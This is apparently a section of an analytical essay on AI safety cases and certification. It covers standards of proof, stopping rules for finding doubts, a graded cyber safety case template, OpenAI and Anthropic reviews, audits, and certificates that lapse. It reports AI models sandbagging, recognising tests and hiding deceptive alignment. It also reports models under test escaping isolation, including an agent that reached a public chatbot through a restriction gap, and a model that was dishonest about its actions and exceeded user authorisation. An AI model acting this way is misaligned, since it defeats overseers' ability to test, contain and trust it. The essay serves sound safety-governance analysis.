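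Agreement is a better test of whether reviewers have settled the doubts they know about. Barrett and colleagues used it in an experiment with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of one language model playing different experts. It stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed more, though the result fell just short of the usual 5 per cent significance level. Agreement may therefore be some evidence that an answer is right. But copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, as are colleagues who trained together, so they can agree about every doubt on the list without noticing that one is missing.

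A falling rate of new doubts bears more directly on what the list may have missed. If each of the first few sessions finds several serious doubts and the later ones find none, the reviewers have probably found most of those that people like them can find. The rule works only if they keep trying, since tired reviewers also find fewer doubts. It also supports less than it seems to. Suppose every session has the same chance of finding a new serious doubt, independently of the others. The formula for clean tests then applies, with sessions in place of conversations:

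| Sessions in a row with no new serious doubt | Chance per session that they rule out at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 78 per cent |
| 3 | above 63 per cent |
| 10 | above 26 per cent |
| 59 | above 5 per cent |

Few boards could hold 59 sessions, so a falling rate is a reasonable ground to end a search but not strong evidence that the list is complete.

Who takes part matters as much as the number of sessions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team first criticise its own case, then hand it to colleagues who did not work on it, and finally to outsiders. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. OpenAI's procedure for approving releases gives no one this role of challenger.

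### Ending the search for M

Suppose the board adopts the falling-rate rule for S. Before the review starts, it decides to stop after three sessions in a row with no new doubt serious enough to overturn S. It brings different people to each session, including safety engineers, pharmacists, patients and outside testers, and pays a bonus for every serious doubt they find. The first three sessions produce six, three and one, and the next three produce none, so the board ends the search with ten doubts on its list.

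It still has to answer them. Suppose the developer eliminates seven, leaving c1, e1 and e2, so the count is 7|10. The board can deal with e2 by dropping a2, the argument from the clinicians' 200 hours, and relying on the test conversations alone. It can't then deal with e1 by dropping a1, because a1 would be the only argument left for S. It also can't accept e1 as a residual doubt, because dangerous answers to a few questions that the tests left out could put M's overall rate at twice the limit, which is not a negligible risk.

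Under Assurance 2.0, S therefore remains unsupported, although the board has followed its stopping rule and answered most of the doubts. The developer could test e1 with a small supervised trial on real patients. It would also have to find out why the earlier model failed before anyone could dismiss c1. If both efforts succeeded, the board could accept S for the version of M it had reviewed.

The search would start again when the developer changed M or when patients began to use it differently. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. To prevent this, the board could name in advance the events that would reopen its review, such as a new version of M, a dangerous answer to a patient, or a kind of question the tests had left out.

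## Whether meeting a standard certifies that an AI system is safe

If a trial with real patients removes the doubt about M's test conversations, and the developer explains why the earlier model failed, the review board can accept S. The developer may then want to advertise M as certified safe. Whether that would be honest depends on what the board has certified.

### Three meanings of "certify"

A board that certifies a claim may be vouching for any of these:

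- The record meets the standard. Given the premises, weights and thresholds that the board adopted, the arguments for the claim satisfy the definition.
- The claim is probably true.
- The decision to proceed is justified, given the alternatives and how bad each possible mistake would be.

M can pass one of these tests and fail another. With the board's original weights, the evidence for S is clear and convincing, as anyone who knows the definition can check. But the same board might have thought that the developer had only a 1 per cent chance of achieving its goal of one dangerous answer in a million. In that case, after 30,000 clean conversations, conservative Bayesian inference would guarantee only that the probability of S is at least 0.16. The board could not detect this conflict from the definitions of the standards alone.

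If the board had given the developer an even chance, S would have a probability of at least 0.951, above the threshold of 0.9 set by how bad each kind of error would be. Releasing M everywhere could still be the wrong decision, because the option of trying it first in a few clinics raises the threshold for full release to about 0.98. The trial would be justified at a probability of 0.68, which is too low for anyone to call S established.

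Strictly speaking, a guilty verdict certifies only that the evidence presented at trial met the criminal standard of proof. People infer that the defendant is probably guilty because they trust that standard and know that a defence lawyer tried to defeat the case. To infer from a safety certificate that an AI system is probably safe, they need similar grounds, namely a standard they can trust and the knowledge that someone tried to defeat the safety case.

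### Grading a published argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. This is the argument that Barrett and colleagues later used to try out Assurance 2.0. It suited the models of its time. OpenAI has since judged that Astra meets its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so nobody could honestly complete the template for Astra. But the steps are unusually explicit, which makes them easy to grade:

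1. Every attack is either conventional or novel, so the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if it poses none of either kind.
2. The developer will watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline if necessary.
3. Experts list the conventional threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. If the system cannot help with the easiest, it probably cannot help with the rest.
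4. One of the easiest is an attack on critical infrastructure by a "technical non-expert". The system must not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. Security exercises stand in for real attacks, and the pass mark reflects what an apprentice could do.
6. The system scores below the pass mark, although the testers tried to get its best performance.

Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters, all of which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claims rather than arguments that the system is dangerous. Under the Carneades definitions, this means that nothing weighs against any claim. With the thresholds used for M, any argument weighing more than 0.5 would then put its claim beyond reasonable doubt. Because this result is odd, the table uses the standards in their ordinary sense, in which an unanswered doubt still counts against a claim. It also assumes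 that a developer has completed the template carefully for a weak model.

| Claim | Doubts listed | Highest standard it could meet | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional and novel attacks cover all attacks | none | beyond reasonable doubt | nobody's, since it is true by definition |
| The developer can contain novel attacks | harm may come too fast for monitoring; the developer has strong reasons not to withdraw its product | scintilla | the developer's, about its own future conduct |
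| The list of threats includes the easiest | governments keep some methods of attack secret | preponderance, or clear and convincing if a government agency confirms the list | outside security experts' |
| The exercises and pass mark are suitable | testers may choose exercises that the system does badly; separate scores may miss how skills combine | preponderance | those of experts, whom the developer may choose |
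| The system scored below the pass mark | none | beyond reasonable doubt | those of anyone who can repeat the tests |
| The testers got its best performance | others may know better techniques; attackers may have better training data; a sudden jump in ability could let the system hide what it can do | preponderance | the testers' |

Another reviewer could reasonably set some of these grades one level higher or lower. The test result is the strongest empirical step, but it is also the one people are least likely to dispute. The top claim depends on every step, so on these grades it has only a scintilla of evidence. The weak step is the promise to contain novel attacks, which Barrett and colleagues tried to strengthen with a seven-day shutdown procedure.

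Goemans and colleagues recommend a cautious limit on the system's score to address some of the doubts. Suppose an apprentice solves 40 per cent of the exercises, and better techniques have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 percentage points. A developer that sets the limit at 25 per cent allows for attackers who get more out of the system than its testers did. This allowance works like the margin β, except that the developer has to estimate it from earlier models, which may have had less hidden ability.

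Goemans and colleagues assume two further claims without offering evidence or argument. The first is that only the choice of exercises and the pass mark could make the tests unsuitable. The second is that a low score can mislead only through poor testing technique or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. For an audience that doesn't accept these assumptions, both claims fail even the scintilla standard. The same template can therefore succeed or fail on identical test results, depending on which assumptions the audience accepts.

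The inference from the easiest threats to the rest also deserves more doubt than Goemans and colleagues give it. It relies on ranking threats by how much skill people need to carry them out, but a model that fails at something people find easy can still do well at something they find hard.

Goemans and colleagues do not present the template as a guarantee of safety. They concede that it treats each claim as simply true once supported, and they suggest attaching probabilities in future. They decline to put a number on the top claim because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical limit on risk. They also leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable given the benefits, so the template cannot show that a release is justified even if every claim in it is true. Buhl and colleagues likewise did not claim that their own sketch would be sufficient or sound,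 even for near-term systems.

### Safety throughout development

Besides the missing argument about novel attacks, Feakins and colleagues object that arguments of this kind infer safety from testers finding no problem at the time of release. Aerospace engineers also run tests, such as checking how propellers withstand bird strikes. But Feakins and colleagues say an aircraft is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes during testing is only part of the evidence. They add that none of the work they cite on safety cases for frontier AI had passed formal peer review.

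Their own case study starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The first hazard it examines is that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the argument covers what the developer does during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for every stage.

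They also show how a developer might record its reasoning about weapons. Training data at this scale will always include some dangerous information, so the developer trains the model on human feedback. That method is imperfect, so the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the developer had kept a record like this for M, it would have had to explain why it used the filter again after the earlier model failed. The doubt behind c1 would have come up during development, before a board member had to raise it.

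This is a better way to find defeaters, but the case study still falls short of its top goal. Its evidence would show that the developer had controlled two hazards as thoroughly as it could, which may not be enough. Feakins and colleagues offer it as an illustration and say there are many other hazards.

For the decision itself, Feakins and colleagues use the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The rule concerns whether a decision is justified, and someone can satisfy it without showing that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm seems infinite. They think the rule eases this problem,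 but it can do so only if someone puts a finite value on the loss, because no cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying safety cases to training as well as release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

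OpenAI did not name a standard of proof that the safety case must meet, though some parts of the proposal call for thresholds. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set limits that would block a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to a model that employees or customers are already using.

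The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a proposal that uses a voting rule instead of a standard. Several senior managers, such as a head of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist, review a training run, and any of them can veto it. The managers in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account.

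A veto rule determines how many people a safety case must convince, whatever standard of proof determines how strongly it must convince each of them. Suppose three managers each hold a veto, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous run 30 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, all three will approve it only 2.7 per cent of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30 per cent. A veto rule can also block more safe runs. If each manager would wrongly refuse 10 per cent of safe runs, independent judgement would block about 27 per cent of them.

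OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review their decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This process adds people who can refuse to let a model proceed, but the word "sufficient" leaves the standard as open as it was in the Preparedness Framework.

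### Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic, another leading developer, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, it reported findings on two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, defines both levels.

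The table sets out the main findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, with the support and the outside checks that Anthropic cites in its summary or elsewhere:

| Finding | Main support | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 reached | Anthropic treats the model as having this capability | none named in the summary |
| CB-2 not reached | results differ only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and several disqualifying weaknesses remain | none named in the summary |
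| Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | ability at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1; no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | external testing, with consistent findings |
| Risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 | a review of that report by METR in October |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and another organisation, Frontier Design, among those that tested the model before release.

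The finding that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 depends on the earlier finding about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 and 95 per cent sure that Opus 5.5 is no better in the respects that matter. The probability that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 could then be as low as 0.85. If Anthropic cleared three later models by comparing each with the one before, again with 95 per cent confidence each time, the probability for the last model could be as low as 0.70. Small improvements can also add up to a large one without showing up in any single comparison.

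Anthropic had already used comparison with a predecessor to assess Claude Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi noted that Anthropic had judged the model to be below the thresholds because Mythos had not passed them and the two models were about equally capable. He thought this made sense but complained that the model had reached the top of the scale on the autonomy tests, so Anthropic was relying on general impressions. Once every new model gets full marks on a test, its scores can no longer be used to tell which model is more dangerous.

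Anthropic also reports several things it did not find. It saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities and found no evidence of a critical-severity way around its safeguards. These findings resemble dialectical validity in that no argument against the claim survives. How much they support the claim depends on how hard someone looked for counterevidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, most of which are about how likely something is or how much harm to expect. One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", a serious and general fault in a model's aims that testers have missed, is "very unlikely". It is supported by four sub-claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments that trained models adversarially, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their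 alignment. Two of the sub-claims are that the fault is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

None of the four considerations is as strong as the claim they support. Under the Carneades rule of using only the strongest argument, they would show only that the fault is "unlikely". Anthropic's stronger conclusion requires the considerations to add to one another. Suppose that "unlikely" means a probability of 0.15 and "somewhat unlikely" means 0.3, and that each consideration alone would move a reviewer from even odds to the corresponding figure. The combined probability of the fault is then about 0.006 if the four are independent, but stays at 0.15 if they all depend on the same evidence. Some overlap is likely, because a fault that a model hides well could affect both Anthropic's experience of earlier models and its tests of the current ones.

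Another of the eight claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe. This claim serves the same purpose as the assumptions that Goemans and colleagues left unsupported, but Anthropic argues for it. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors in the reasoning, but a model from the same family as those being assessed is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

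METR's check was also limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Reviewers with only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the stated facts, but not whether those facts are right. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. The review appeared on 20 October, four weeks after Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

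### An accepted premise that failed

Testers must isolate a model from real computer systems to test safely whether it can attack them. Isolation is therefore a premise of the argument that the test is safe to run. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests were internal and that one of the models was unreleased.

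In the Carneades system, an argument with a false premise keeps its full weight for as long as the audience assumes the premise. Raising the threshold α from 0.5 to 0.9 protects an audience from weak arguments, but it would not have helped here, because an audience that was sure of the isolation could have given this argument a weight of 0.95.

After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. Greater uncertainty about the size of a risk can raise the overall estimate of that risk. Suppose a reviewer had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent. If she now thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 per cent, her overall estimate rises to about 0.11 per cent, eleven times what it was.

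OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone, and now organises its protections in four layers so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm or alert someone. If each layer failed 10 per cent of the time and the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But a very capable model may defeat several layers for the same reason. Suppose that in 1 per cent of attempts the model is capable enough to have a 50 per cent chance of defeating each layer. Each layer's overall failure rate rises only from 10 to 10.4 per cent, but the chance that all four fail rises about sevenfold. A safety case that multiplies the layers' failure rates therefore needs evidence that the layers fail independently.

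OpenAI tightened its isolation in August, but the repaired premise failed again within weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI has since set teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its test environments.

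These events support the objection that reviewers cannot answer a doubt they have not listed. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered only threats in which a person uses the system to attack someone. They left systems that attack on their own to later research and called such capabilities speculative. Less than two years later, a safety case with the same list of threats would have missed the incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives another example. When OpenAI employees began using a model built for long tasks, there were failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited access.

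The same episode also supports certification, if the certificate is narrow in scope and quick to revoke. OpenAI had given only a limited group access to the model, so it found the failures before the public could use the model. This argument works for failures that begin small, but not if the first sign of an unlisted problem is a catastrophe.

A review also supports a claim better if it sometimes leads to refusal. If developers approved every model, approval would not be evidence of safety. In September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty about its own actions and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. This shows that the company's tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that safety concerns alone would do so, because the same faults would have annoyed customers, and thezvi reports that OpenAI's chief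 executive described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A refusal would be more convincing if the model were commercially attractive and failed only on safety.

### Who could serve as the audience

A developer that judges its own safety case sets the weights for arguments from which it benefits, and it may also set the thresholds. Between its last two risk reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, and a revision can make it stricter, but the developer is still changing the standard for its own case, which a court would not let the prosecution do between trials.

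Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose view Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks safety cases worsen the judgement of the people involved, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A developer that sets out to prove its system safe may overlook signs that it is not. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk from the start. Both positions support giving the final judgement to someone who did not write the case.

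Independent auditors are one possibility. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts verify developers' safety claims, with secure access to confidential information such as training records and staff interviews. They define four AI Assurance Levels for such audits:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend it for frontier AI in general.
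- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and covers the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

A standard of proof sets how strong the arguments for a claim must be, while an assurance level reflects how much the auditors take on trust when they judge those arguments. In the Carneades system, auditors at a low level assume that many of the company's statements are true, whereas at a higher level the company has to establish them. A claim can therefore be beyond reasonable doubt at level 1 and fail at a higher level.

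Auditors who trust M's developer would accept that the 30,000 clean conversations came from its first attempt. If they had access to the developer's records, they might find that thirteen earlier versions had failed the same test. The weight of a1 should then fall sharply, although the conversations have not changed.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria rather than only confirm tests the company selected. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a new body to oversee auditors, because a company that pays for its audit can look for a lenient firm. These safeguards would answer much of the complaint about self-chosen weights. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI systems and could gain from the proposal, though the paper's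 argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

Independent auditors may still lack a defence lawyer's motive to look for objections. A board could create that motive by paying one team to attack the safety case and having another judge the result.

Unlike private auditors, a regulator could demand information and forbid a release. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. A law with such requirements would still have to set a standard. If it required only a "sufficient" safety case, the regulator would have to decide each time what counts as sufficient, and developers could not know in advance how much evidence to collect.

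An industry body could set common thresholds in advance, so that no single company could adjust its own after seeing the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form such a body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. But its founders would be companies that have to meet the thresholds, so outsiders would need a say in setting them.

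### A certificate that can lapse

Evidence about an AI system goes out of date faster than evidence about a bridge. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or people use it differently. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. Events such as a new release or a serious incident would also trigger a fresh review.

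On this approach, M's certificate would record that the board had accepted S for a particular version of M and particular kinds of patients, without describing M as safe. It would state the standard used and its thresholds, who judged the evidence, what they saw and what they assumed, for example that patients would keep asking the kinds of questions they had asked in the trial. The certificate would lapse if the developer replaced the filter or offered M to hospitals in another language.

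The board also needs a rule for what happens in ordinary use. Suppose it reviews M after every 100,000 conversations and can recognise every dangerous answer. A system exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would produce ten on average. The results would then support these conclusions at 95 per cent confidence:

| Dangerous answers in 100,000 conversations | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | S is true |
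| 5 to 15 | neither |
| 16 or more | S is false |

The certificate lapses at the fifth dangerous answer if the developer has to keep proving S, and at the sixteenth if critics have to disprove it. The stricter rule would often take the certificate away from a safe system. If M's true rate of dangerous answers were half the limit, M would still produce five or more in about 56 per cent of reviews. If a review found between 5 and 15, the board could return M to supervised use while it collects more data.

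A certificate that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe has to lapse before one occurs, on signs such as a model getting out of its test environment or a monitor missing a known problem. Anthropic did something similar when it changed its rating after the July disclosures, in response to incidents far less serious than the harm it was assessing. A board that uses such signs should choose them before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain one away.
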